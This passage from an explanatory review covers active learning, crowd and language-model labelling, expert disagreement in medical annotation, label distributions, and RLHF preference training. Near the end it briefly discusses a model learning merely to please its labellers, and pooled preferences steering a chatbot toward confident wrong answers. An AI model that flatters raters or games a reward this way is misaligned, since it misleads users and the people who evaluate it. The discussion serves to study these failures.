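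The mixed strategy clearly beat all three on the proton beam and appendicitis reviews, but the researchers had used those two while developing the method, so the other two are a fairer test. On those, it was much better at the start. On the DST review, the expert-only and unanimity methods caught up after about 30,000 units, which would pay for 300 expert labels, enough for less than 4% of the abstracts. For a time, the expert-only method was slightly ahead. On the omega 3 review, the unanimity method was better for part of the run. So the mixed strategy helps most when a developer can afford experts for only a small part of the data.

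The results also depend on a very low wage for the crowd. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* paid crowd workers £9 an hour, or about $12. At that wage, a physician working at the same speed would cost 12.5 times as much as a crowd worker, and the expert query in the example above would score 0.12, twice as much as the crowd query. When Nguyen and colleagues lowered the expert's price to 25, their method still did well overall. When they gave both kinds of mistake equal weight, other strategies beat it in the earlier stages.

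### The assumption that experts are never wrong

Step 2 adds no loss for an abstract that an expert has labelled. Nguyen and colleagues call this a simplification that is often nearly true. They cite a study in which reviewers agreed on 96% to 97% of abstracts, and most mistakes were irrelevant abstracts that reviewers let through.

That figure can hide substantial disagreement about which abstracts are relevant, because most are irrelevant. If two reviewers each select 50 of 1,000 abstracts and agree on 96.5% of the decisions, they disagree on 35 abstracts. Both selected only about 33, and at least one selected about 68, so they agree on fewer than half of the abstracts that either thought relevant. These are the decisions that matter most. Even if nearly all the disagreements were harmless extra inclusions, the agreement rate wouldn't reveal relevant abstracts that both reviewers missed.

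The experiment couldn't test the assumption either, since it used the experts' labels as the correct answers. The assumption is plainly false in other fields. Yan and colleagues note that radiologists regularly disagree about the same image. A simple improvement would be to estimate an error rate for experts as well, so that the algorithm could ask a second expert when a mistake would have serious consequences.

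The method's assumption about the crowd may do more harm. It estimates how often workers are right about relevant and irrelevant abstracts, using those that experts have also labelled, and then treats the five workers' mistakes as independent. If 5% of abstracts are relevant and each worker is right 80% of the time, the votes work out like this:

| Workers voting "relevant" | Chance that it is relevant | Majority label | Expected loss |
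|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.005% | Irrelevant | 0.0005 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.08% | Irrelevant | 0.008 |
| 2 of 5 | 1.3% | Irrelevant | 0.13 |
| 3 of 5 | 17% | Relevant | 0.83 |
| 4 of 5 | 77% | Relevant | 0.23 |
| 5 of 5 | 98% | Relevant | 0.02 |

Experts would spend most of their time on narrow votes for inclusion and almost none on unanimous rejections. But if a technical term misleads all the workers, the missed studies will be among the unanimous rejections. If only 1% of those rejections were relevant, the expected loss on each would be 0.1, about 200 times the estimate in the table. Experts could check for this with little effort by reviewing a small random sample of the unanimous rejections.

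### Learning where the cheaper annotator goes wrong

Nguyen and colleagues modelled the crowd as equally accurate on every relevant abstract. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, instead tried to learn which examples a cheap annotator gets wrong. Their strong labeller is an expert, such as a physician, whose answers define what is correct. The cheap annotator, or weak labeller, might be a medical resident who diagnoses common cases well but makes mistakes on rare ones.

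The algorithm trains a second classifier, the difference classifier, to predict where the resident's answer will differ from the physician's. It sends those cases to the physician and the rest to the resident. If the classifier wrongly predicts a difference, the physician wastes only a little time, but if it misses one, the resident's wrong answer goes into the training data. Collecting more data won't remove such mistakes, because they follow a pattern. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore put a strict limit on missed differences first, and then minimise the number of cases that go to the physician.

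Training the difference classifier requires both people to label the same cases, which could use up all the savings. To prevent this, the algorithm tracks which classifiers are still plausible given the labels so far. If they all give a case the same label, it accepts that label without asking anyone. It needs to predict the resident's mistakes only on the remaining cases, known as the disagreement region. If this region contains a tenth of all cases, training the difference classifier takes roughly a tenth as many labels. In each round, the algorithm finds the current region, trains a new difference classifier there, collects more labels from the resident or the physician, and halves its target for the remaining error.

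Zhang and Chaudhuri proved that this saves physician labels if the resident agrees with the physician on a good share of the cases near the boundary between diagnoses. A resident who is right only about easy cases doesn't save any physician labels, because the algorithm would have inferred those labels anyway. In the worst case, the number of physician labels grows as fast as without the resident.

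Training the difference classifier usually takes far fewer labels than the main task. Suppose the best possible diagnostic classifier is wrong on 10% of cases and the developer wants to get within one percentage point of it. Leaving out constants, the main task needs labels in proportion to (0.10 / 0.01)² = 100, and the difference classifier in proportion to 0.10 / 0.01 = 10. But the constants in the proof are so large that, with a tenth of cases in the disagreement region, the formula would require more than ten million doubly labelled cases in the final round. The result is therefore a guide to when a cheap annotator is useful, but it doesn't give a realistic budget.

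The proof also requires that the difference classifier can describe the resident's mistakes, which is impossible if the mistakes are random. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) removed this requirement. On a set of handwritten digits with corrupted weak labels, its method needed significantly fewer labels than ordinary training to reach the same accuracy.

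### Galaxy Zoo

Galaxy Zoo asks volunteers to describe the shapes of galaxies in telescope images, for instance whether a galaxy is smooth or has features such as spiral arms. The volunteers don't need a qualification in astronomy, and the project has traditionally collected about 40 answers per galaxy. Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Galaxy Zoo*, trained a neural network to predict what share of volunteers would give each answer, and used it to choose which galaxies the volunteers should label.

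They did not simply choose the galaxies with predictions closest to 50%, because some galaxies are ambiguous and volunteers will always split on them. Instead, they switched off random parts of the network many times to get a set of slightly different networks, and looked for galaxies on which these networks confidently disagreed. The score is

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

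Suppose two networks each predict how a single volunteer will classify a galaxy. If one gives "smooth" a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05, the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49. If both give 0.5 for another galaxy, the average is still 0.5, but the score is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. Ordinary uncertainty sampling would rank the two galaxies equally, although the network would learn only from a label for the first.

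Walmsley and colleagues tested this with volunteers' past answers. To reach the same error in classifying galaxies as smooth or featured, the network needed 256 additional galaxies if it chose them and 640 if they were random, a saving of 60%. On the harder question of whether a galaxy has a central bar, it needed 1,280 instead of 2,048, which they report as a saving of about 35%. These are the largest savings at any point in the runs, and they fall to 43% and 30% when the random galaxies the network started with are included. The advantage disappeared after about 3,000 galaxies for the first question and 6,000 for the second, possibly because the network was too small to learn more. Much of the benefit seems to have come from a more balanced training set, since most galaxies are smooth and the network picked more of the rarer featured ones.

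The project began using the method with live volunteers in June 2019. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues, 2021) reports that the most informative galaxies then got 40 answers each and the others at least five. Getting 40 answers for all 314,000 galaxies would have taken about eight years. About 174,000 of them got roughly five, which saved around six million answers. Most of that saving came from letting the network predict the missing answers, since giving 40 answers to randomly chosen galaxies would have saved just as many. Selecting the most informative galaxies could improve the network, whose predictions were about as accurate as asking 5 to 15 volunteers.

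Galaxy Zoo's algorithm determines how many volunteers to ask, but not which ones. Treating volunteers as interchangeable is reasonable when the goal is to predict how a typical volunteer would answer, but it would be a poor choice if a few volunteers could recognise a rare kind of galaxy that the rest mislabelled.

### Dividing the work between language models and people

Active learning systems can now also choose language models as very cheap annotators. *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes a system that divides examples among large language models, smaller models and people, and picks examples for people to review based on uncertainty and variety. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) replaces human annotators with several language models, and treats a disagreement between them and the small model being trained as a sign that a label may be wrong. The paper reports performance comparable to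 active learning with human labels.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* puts prices on the alternatives. The researchers trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, using labels from crowd workers or from the language model GPT-5.2, and tested all of them against human labels. These are the results for one of the four networks they trained (a perfect score is 1):

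| Training labels | Number | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, chosen by uncertainty | 530 | $44 | 0.703 |
| Crowd | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5.2, same comments | 3,800 | $4.10 | 0.760 |
| GPT-5.2, nearly the whole pool | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 |

The largest set of GPT-5.2 labels outperformed the 3,800 crowd labels on three of the four networks and cost less than a tenth as much. On the fourth, the crowd labels did better, 0.740 to 0.718. Results on other tasks have differed. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) cites a comparison in which models trained on language models' labels consistently did worse than models trained on human labels.

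This saving comes from replacing the crowd rather than dividing the work with it. At these prices, a crowd label costs about 80 times as much as a GPT-5.2 label, which is close to the ratio of expert to crowd costs in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. Labelling all 25,974 comments would cost about $2,160 with the crowd and $28 with the model. If the model labelled everything and people relabelled 10%, the total would be about $244, nearly all of it spent on people. The saving in a mixed system therefore depends almost entirely on how few examples people have to relabel and whether those are the ones the model gets wrong.

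Active learning usually sends people the examples on which a model has low confidence, but the TikTok results suggest that reviewers would then miss the mistakes a model makes with high confidence. Classifiers trained on crowd labels had a confidence above 0.90 on 2% to 14% of the comments they misclassified. The share was 11% to 30% for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on labels from another model, Qwen3.5.

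Choosing by topic may work better. GPT-5.2 labelled comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, but it nearly matched people on several other topics. Zhang and Chaudhuri's difference classifier is meant to learn this kind of pattern. A developer could have people relabel a small sample from each topic, then send them only comments on the topics with large gaps. Changing the question is sometimes even cheaper. Asking GPT-5.2 separately whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively reduced the gap on welfare and economic competition from 29 points to under one.

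Spending more money or computation on an answer makes sense only if it is likely to improve the answer. *The Differential Reasoning Router* applies this idea to a single language model, which can either answer directly or reason at length first. Since extra reasoning doesn't always help with hard examples, the method estimates how much it would improve each answer. Similarly, an expert may judge an ambiguous comment no better than the model does.

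### When choosing examples does not help

All these methods rely on the chosen examples being more useful than random ones, which often isn't the case. In the TikTok study, four selection rules failed to beat random choice reliably. With crowd labels, uncertainty sampling finished slightly ahead of random choice on all four networks, by 0.002 to 0.026. With GPT-5.2's labels, it finished ahead on two, level on one and behind on one. The researchers think this is partly because a language model had already reduced 277,902 comments to the 25,974 about immigration. A selection rule is most useful when it can find rare, relevant examples, as it did with featured galaxies, and here the language model had already found them.

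Uncertainty sampling can also get stuck on a boundary that isn't the best one. Lecture slides on *active learning* give an example with four clusters that contain 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. The first random labels come mostly from the two large clusters, so the model's boundary falls between them, and all later labels come from examples near that boundary. The model ends up with an error of 5%, however many labels are collected, although a boundary with an error of 2.5% exists. One remedy is to choose examples at random with known probabilities and weight them as Nguyen and colleagues did.

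Selection has drawbacks that these comparisons leave out. Experts may have to wait while the model retrains, and labels chosen to suit one model may be less useful for its replacement. A developer who is buying a few hundred labels and needs to find a rare category has good reason to try selection. With a well-filtered pool and cheap labels, random choice is probably the better default. In either case, the developer needs a separate random sample with trustworthy labels for testing, because a test set of the examples hardest for the model would misrepresent its accuracy.

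## What is done when experts disagree

Experts often give different answers to the same question, so hiring them doesn't guarantee one correct label for each example. Budd, Robinson and Kainz (2019) point out in *A Survey on Active Learning and Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning* that this variation makes it unclear what should count as a gold-standard label in medical imaging. Even a biopsy needs a pathologist to interpret it. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) cite a study of 60 melanoma cases in three Spanish hospitals in which the average kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was only about 0.5.

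A developer can take a vote, ask a senior expert to decide, have the experts discuss the case, or keep all the answers. The best choice depends on why the experts disagree.

### Grading photographs of the retina

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors grade this damage from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared individual grades, majority votes and adjudication, in which discussion or a senior judge resolves conflicting labels into one.

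Krause and colleagues had three fellowship-trained retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs independently. The specialists then reviewed every photograph they disagreed on, partly online and partly in live sessions, until all three agreed. The study used these agreed grades as the reference standard. Three other ophthalmologists, all US board-certified, graded the same photographs without discussion.

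| Who graded | Moderate or worse cases detected | Other cases correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist alone | 74.4% to 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Majority of the retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Each ophthalmologist alone | 74.9% to 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

Two of the three specialists detected no more of these cases than the ophthalmologists did, even though both specialists had helped set the standard. The ophthalmologists' vote detected more than any specialist working alone, so on this measure adding two opinions improved detection more than the extra training did.

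The specialists' vote still missed 25 of the 210 moderate or worse cases. Discussion changed the grade on 113 photographs, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16. The majority had voted "none" on nearly half of the mild cases (58 of 125). The early signs of the disease are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are easy to overlook. If only one specialist notices a microaneurysm, the other two win the vote, but in a discussion the first can point it out to them.

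A retina specialist also reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the agreed grade. The most common causes were missed microaneurysms (36%), confusion over whether a mark was a real lesion or an artifact such as dust on the lens (20%), and confusion between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage (16%). The discussions also revealed gaps in the grading scale. For instance, it was unclear whether numerous haemorrhages in a photograph of the central retina meant moderate or severe disease. The specialists agreed on more precise definitions, and said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice.

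The agreed grades are probably better than those decided by vote, because many of the corrections involved lesions that anyone on the panel could look at again. But nobody checked the agreed grades against a further test, and a persuasive specialist could have talked the others into a mistake. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing different adjudication panels, which would show how much this matters.

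The choice of reference standard also affected how accurate the models appeared. These are the areas under the ROC curve (AUC) for detecting moderate or worse disease:

| Model | Scored against the specialists' vote | Scored against their agreed grades |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

For mild or worse disease, the choice of reference standard could have changed the decision to use sharper images. Sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the agreed grades, but by less than 0.01 against the vote. In the earlier model's images, a microaneurysm could take up one pixel or less. Sharper images allowed the model to detect it, but the graders' vote had often missed it too, and in those cases detecting it did not improve the model's measured performance against the vote.

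Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time, and Budd and colleagues say that combining several experts' labels is rarely feasible for large, complex datasets. Krause and colleagues trained a model on about 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades and used only 3,737 adjudicated photographs to choose its settings. The model did about as well as an individual specialist. Since it also had more training data and a newer design, the results don't show how much the adjudicated photographs contributed.

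### Eleven consultants and eleven models

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a developer relies on a single expert. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital had each rated the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability), using six readings: the doses of two drugs, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen level in the blood, blood pressure and heart rate. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.383.

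The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another intensive-care dataset. Half the records came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died there. Agreement between pairs of models averaged a kappa of 0.255 and ranged from −0.01, which is no better than chance, to 0.48. The models agreed less about patients who left alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those who died (0.267).

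Consultant C2 had rated 10% of the Glasgow cases E, and C8 had rated 1.7% of them E. C2's model gave an E to 11.2% of the new records (about 290), and C8's model to 1.5% (about 40). A hospital using C2's model would therefore get about seven times as many warnings of severe instability as one using C8's. Both models reproduced their own consultant's ratings well, which suggests that C2 and C8 applied fairly consistent but different rules. With only 60 training cases, though, a few different ratings can change a model considerably.

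A model trained on the majority ratings of all 11 consultants scored only 0.254 at predicting the patients' outcomes (a perfect score is 1). When the vote included only the consultants whose ratings the models could reproduce best, the score rose to 0.438. Sylolypavan and colleagues therefore recommend checking how learnable each expert's labels are before combining them. This would catch erratic labelling, but not an expert who is consistently wrong. The test may also have favoured some consultants. It counted only A as right for survivors and only E for patients who died, so consultants who rarely used either letter were bound to do badly.

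The researchers also suggest that there may be no "super expert" whose opinion should settle disputes. Their evidence is indirect, because the data were anonymous and they didn't know which consultants were senior. They found only a moderate correlation (0.51) between how well a model reproduced its consultant's ratings and how well it predicted outcomes.

*Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024) found a similar effect with skin images. Four dermatologists marked which visual patterns appeared in each of 204 images. On average, three differed from one another by less than one pattern per image, while the fourth differed from each of them by almost two. A tool trained on one dermatologist's labels made 34 detections that a tool trained on consensus labels missed, but it missed 75 that the consensus-trained tool made. The consensus method mattered less, since majority voting and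 a statistical estimate differed by only 0.25 patterns per image.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Sylolypavan and colleagues list four sources of inconsistent labels: insufficient information, insufficient expertise, human error and subjectivity. Training can help with insufficient expertise. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, agreement among people judging wounds rose with relevant education and training. Subjectivity is too broad for a single remedy, so it helps to separate it into ambiguous cases, different thresholds and different values.

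| Why qualified experts disagree | How to recognise it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | An expert changes the answer on a second look | Relabelling |
| Missing information | The answer depends on a fact that nobody supplied | More context |
| An ambiguous case | Experts remain split after seeing everything available | A distribution of labels |
| Different thresholds | Experts rank cases alike but draw the line in different places | Adjudication to agree on a definition |
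| Different values | Experts agree on the facts but not on which mistake is worse | A stated value choice |

Showing someone the same case twice can reveal slips by experts as well as by crowd workers, but researchers often omit this check. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. If experts often disagree with themselves, some of their disagreement with colleagues must also be random.

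Borgohain and Mariathas's own data are the best evidence on missing information. HealthBench is a test in which physicians judge whether a chatbot's answer to a medical question meets a written criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 such judgements. On the subset for which other physicians had classified the uncertainty in the question, the results were:

| Uncertainty in the question | Physicians disagreed |
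|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Genuine medical ambiguity made no difference to disagreement. The physicians were judging an answer rather than making a diagnosis, and they may well have agreed that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. Asking for more context should reduce disagreement, but probably not by much overall, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation. Replacing individual physicians wouldn't have helped much either, as leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual ones reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

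Some photographs probably don't contain enough information for anyone to diagnose them. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), dermatologists did badly on skin images that several neural networks had all misclassified, and recognised none of the basal cell carcinomas among them. However, images that every network seems to misclassify are also more likely to be mislabelled, so a developer should recheck the labels before concluding that the images are ambiguous.

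When a disease develops gradually, experts often disagree about where to set the threshold for a diagnosis. Doctors who examine premature babies' eyes look for plus disease, an abnormality of the retina's blood vessels that helps to identify babies who need treatment. *SmartPlus* (2025) attributes disagreement about plus disease mainly to experts' different cut-off points, and proposes a continuous severity score instead of categories. Doctors would still need a cut-off for treatment, but they could openly set a single one instead of each applying their own.

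The consultants in Glasgow probably had different thresholds too. In a later test, Sylolypavan and colleagues combined each model's ratings over a patient's last five hours. When they changed only the cut-offs for turning the combined rating into a prediction, the average kappa for patients who died rose from 0.33 to 0.59.

Better definitions can't settle a disagreement about values. Two consultants may agree that a patient has a 5% chance of deteriorating, but one keeps the patient in intensive care while the other wants the bed for someone sicker. Krause and colleagues made such a choice when they set their model to be very sensitive, because missing disease is the worse mistake in screening. As a result, 53 of the model's 56 errors of two or more grades were overestimates of the disease.

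### Training and scoring on a distribution of labels

If six out of ten experts say that an image shows a disease, a majority vote gives it the same label as an image on which all ten agree. The alternative is to keep the shares, 0.6 and 0.4, as a label distribution. Liu and colleagues trained their skin classifier on such shares, and the loss formula given earlier shows what difference this makes:

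| Model's probability of disease | Loss with the label 0.6 / 0.4 | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.05 |

Training on the majority label pushes the model to be more confident than the experts were, whereas training on the distribution of the experts' labels pushes its confidence towards 0.6.

Developers can also score models on distributions. Lionetti and colleagues use a soft version of the AUC, in which an image with a share of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one:

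soft AUC = [sum of p_j × (1 − p_i) over all pairs in which the model ranks image j above image i] / [sum of p × sum of (1 − p)],

where p is the share of experts who called an image positive. Suppose all the experts call image W positive, 60% call X positive, 40% call Y positive and none call Z positive.

| Model's ranking, most to least likely | Ordinary AUC, using the majority vote | Soft AUC |
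|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| W, Y, X, Z | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| X, W, Y, Z | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The ordinary AUC heavily penalises the model that swaps X and Y, two images on which the experts were almost evenly split, but doesn't penalise the model that ranks X above W, on which all the experts agreed. The soft AUC instead scores the first model higher than the second. Even the best possible ranking has a soft AUC of only 0.84, because no ranking can be completely right when the experts disagree.

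Lionetti and colleagues found such reversals in real data from skin images and chest X-rays, where soft measures often changed which model came first. The rankings from soft measures were also more stable when the researchers resampled the annotations. They note that nobody has yet shown that training on uncertain labels improves a model's soft scores, although this seems likely.

A distribution based on a few experts can be badly wrong. If 60% of all qualified experts would call an image positive, three randomly chosen ones will still be unanimous 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and the image will look clear-cut. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) deal with this by generating many sets of probabilities consistent with the dermatologists' diagnoses, scoring the model against each set, and averaging the results. They found that ignoring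 the uncertainty made models look more accurate than they were.

Disagreement among experts can also make a model's low score hard to interpret. *Closing the AI generalization gap* (Rikhye, 2024) reports how often the right condition was among the first three diagnoses for skin cases. In one dataset, dermatologists' accuracy was 92% when a panel of three had agreed and 62% when all three had disagreed, while the model's accuracy fell from 82% to 63%. The model was therefore behind the dermatologists on the easy cases but about level with them on the hard ones. An overall average would hide this difference.

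### Offensive language and other subjective questions

When the answer depends partly on who is asked, as with offensive language, a majority vote can erase a minority's view without correcting any mistake. Suppose 20% of readers find a phrase insulting because it is aimed at people like them. A majority of five randomly chosen readers will label it inoffensive about 94% of the time. In the Chicago study, a larger group of graduate students would have outvoted the community members.

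Researchers have developed ways to predict such differences instead of averaging them away. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement. In one task, systems predict the share of annotators who will choose each label. In another, they predict which label a particular annotator will choose. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reports that the rules let systems use earlier labels from that annotator and some demographic information. For yes-or-no labels, the first task's score is the sum of the errors in the predicted shares, so lower is better. A system that predicts 70% "yes" and 30% "no" when the annotators were evenly split gets 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. For ratings on a scale, the score also accounts for distance, so confusing a 1 with a 2 adds less to the score than confusing a 1 with a 5.

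Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, showed that predictions of individual annotators' labels can be used to estimate the share of annotators who choose each label. They gave language models examples of each annotator's labels, had the models predict that person's other labels, and combined the predictions into shares. The results were competitive with those of systems that predicted the shares directly. A developer could therefore track who objects to a comment as well as how many people do.

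The usual reply is that a system still has to act on one answer. A moderator either removes the comment or leaves it up, and a doctor either refers the patient or doesn't. For a medical decision, a doctor can choose using only the probability of disease, p, and how bad each mistake would be. If missing a disease is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the doctor should refer the patient whenever 10 × p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 9%.

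This calculation doesn't work for offensive language, because 30% of readers taking offence doesn't mean there is a 30% chance the comment is offensive. Someone has to decide whose reactions count and how many objections are enough. A platform might remove a comment if a third of the group the comment targets would find it insulting. Developers who use majority voting also make this decision, by counting everyone equally and setting the threshold at half, but they rarely present it as a decision.

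Recent medical work supports parts of both positions. Borgohain and Mariathas want benchmarks to preserve the full distribution of labels, so that people can distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. But their results also show that some disagreement comes from badly specified questions, and preserving that disagreement would only preserve the fault in the question. It is probably best to correct slips and supply missing facts first, then keep the remaining individual labels and separately state the rule for acting on them. The developer can then change the rule later without having the data labeled again.

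### What reporting standards require

Medical reporting standards mostly call for researchers to describe their expert panels, without prescribing who should be on them. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets out the minimum that a study of an AI diagnostic test should report. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes enough detail about the reference standard for others to replicate it, and the level of expertise that the system's users need. It doesn't set a minimum number of expert readers or specify their qualifications.

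Researchers therefore make very different choices, even for the same disease. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes* (2023), an Egyptian survey, three ophthalmologists with at least three years' experience graded each photograph. If they didn't all agree, a consultant with at least 14 years' experience decided. All of them had passed the exam for a British grading course.

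A Polish study, *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (2022), used three retina specialists with no extra training in grading. They were unanimous on 385 of 670 eyes, and the 28 eyes that received three different grades went to adjudication. They agreed mostly on healthy eyes. Of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild, the specialists had agreed on severity for only two. Under the Egyptian rule, all 285 disputed eyes would have gone to a senior consultant, instead of 28.

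How disagreements are settled can affect a system's measured accuracy. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm with the graders in a national screening programme. Retina specialists set the reference standard for some of the images. For images without adjudication, the reference standard was the local grader's severity grade if the algorithm agreed with it. This saved the specialists time, but when the algorithm and the grader made the same mistake on one of those images, both were counted as correct.

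Kellerhuis (2025) reviewed studies that used expert panels as their reference standard and found that gaps in reporting make the studies hard to replicate and may hide sources of bias. Kellerhuis calls for guidance on how to run a panel, and for material on expert panels to be added to STARD and to TRIPOD, a similar guideline for prediction models.

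## Preferences, corrections and rubrics as training feedback

A diagnosis is enough to train a skin classifier. A chatbot's answer is harder to label, because it can be accurate but confusing, or friendly but dangerous, and nobody can list all the possible answers in advance. Developers therefore collect other kinds of feedback. Suppose a chatbot tells someone on a blood-thinning drug that ibuprofen is fine for a headache. A doctor could respond in any of these ways, from least to most informative:

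| Feedback | What the doctor supplies |
|---|---|
| Rating | 2 out of 7 |
| Comparison | A preference for another answer, which says to ask a pharmacist first |
| Demonstration or correction | A better answer, or a new version of the wrong sentence |
| Rule or explanation | "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for people on this drug" |
| Rubric | A list of what any answer to this question should include and avoid, often with weights |

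Ratings are quick, but one doctor may give a 4 to an answer that another would give a 6, much as the Glasgow consultants used the letters A to E differently. Comparing two answers avoids this problem because the same person judges both, but it doesn't show whether the preferred answer is good.

### From choices to a reward

To train on comparisons, developers first fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. They choose its weights so that the scores predict people's choices:

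P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If answers A and B have the same score, the predicted chance that someone prefers A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. The loss for each comparison is −ln of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. When A leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities or the loss.

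The developers then train the chatbot itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those people have compared, so developers usually subtract a penalty, β × ln(P_new / P_old), that grows as the new model's answers become less typical of the old one. The best possible trade-off between score and penalty has a simple form:

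new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

A small β therefore lets a small difference in score have a large effect on what the chatbot writes.

### InstructGPT's labellers

OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, labellers wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written, and the system learned to imitate the answers. They then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model (ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons). Finally, the system was trained on about 31,000 prompts, with only the reward model scoring its answers. In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3.

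OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers through Upwork and Scale AI. The researchers checked how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. They also graded candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts, and asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers were selecting for good judgement by their own standards, and did not test knowledge of medicine, law or other subjects users might ask about. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

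Labellers who had passed the screening test agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, hired from the same companies without a test, agreed on 77.3%, so the screening doesn't seem to have made labellers more consistent. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had been trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The models had therefore learned more than the quirks of a few individuals, though their training data still came from a fairly narrow group.

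Agreement was lower in the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where the researchers agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers also warned against having the same labellers train and evaluate a model, because good results might only show that the model had learned to please those labellers.

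Screening later put more emphasis on labellers' agreement with experts. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes keeping only labellers who often agree with experts as well as with each other. In a larger change, comparisons had become one of several sources of reward by 2026. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer without a person. For other questions, specialists increasingly write rubrics, and a language model uses them to grade far more answers than the specialists could read. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes work in which automatic checks and rubrics together outperformed either alone.

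### What pooling hides

The preference formula gives each answer one score for everybody, so it treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. When users and experts disagree for a reason, this can rank the worse answer higher. Suppose one answer is confident and wrong, the other is cautious and right, and users choose the wrong one 70% of the time while experts choose it 10% of the time. If users supply 60% of the comparisons, the pooled preference for the wrong answer is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%. If they supply 80%, it rises to 58%, and the wrong answer gets the higher score.

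| Who made the comparisons | Preferred the wrong answer | Its score minus the right answer's | Odds after ideal training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 10% | −2.20 | Billions to 1 for the right answer |
| 60% users, 40% experts | 46% | −0.16 | 5 to 1 for the right answer |
| 80% users, 20% experts | 58% | +0.32 | 25 to 1 for the wrong answer |
| Users only | 70% | +0.85 | 4,800 to 1 for the wrong answer |

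The last column assumes that the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but it tends to make a chatbot strongly favor an answer that won only a small majority of comparisons. In this example, the ranking reverses once users supply more than two thirds of the comparisons, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

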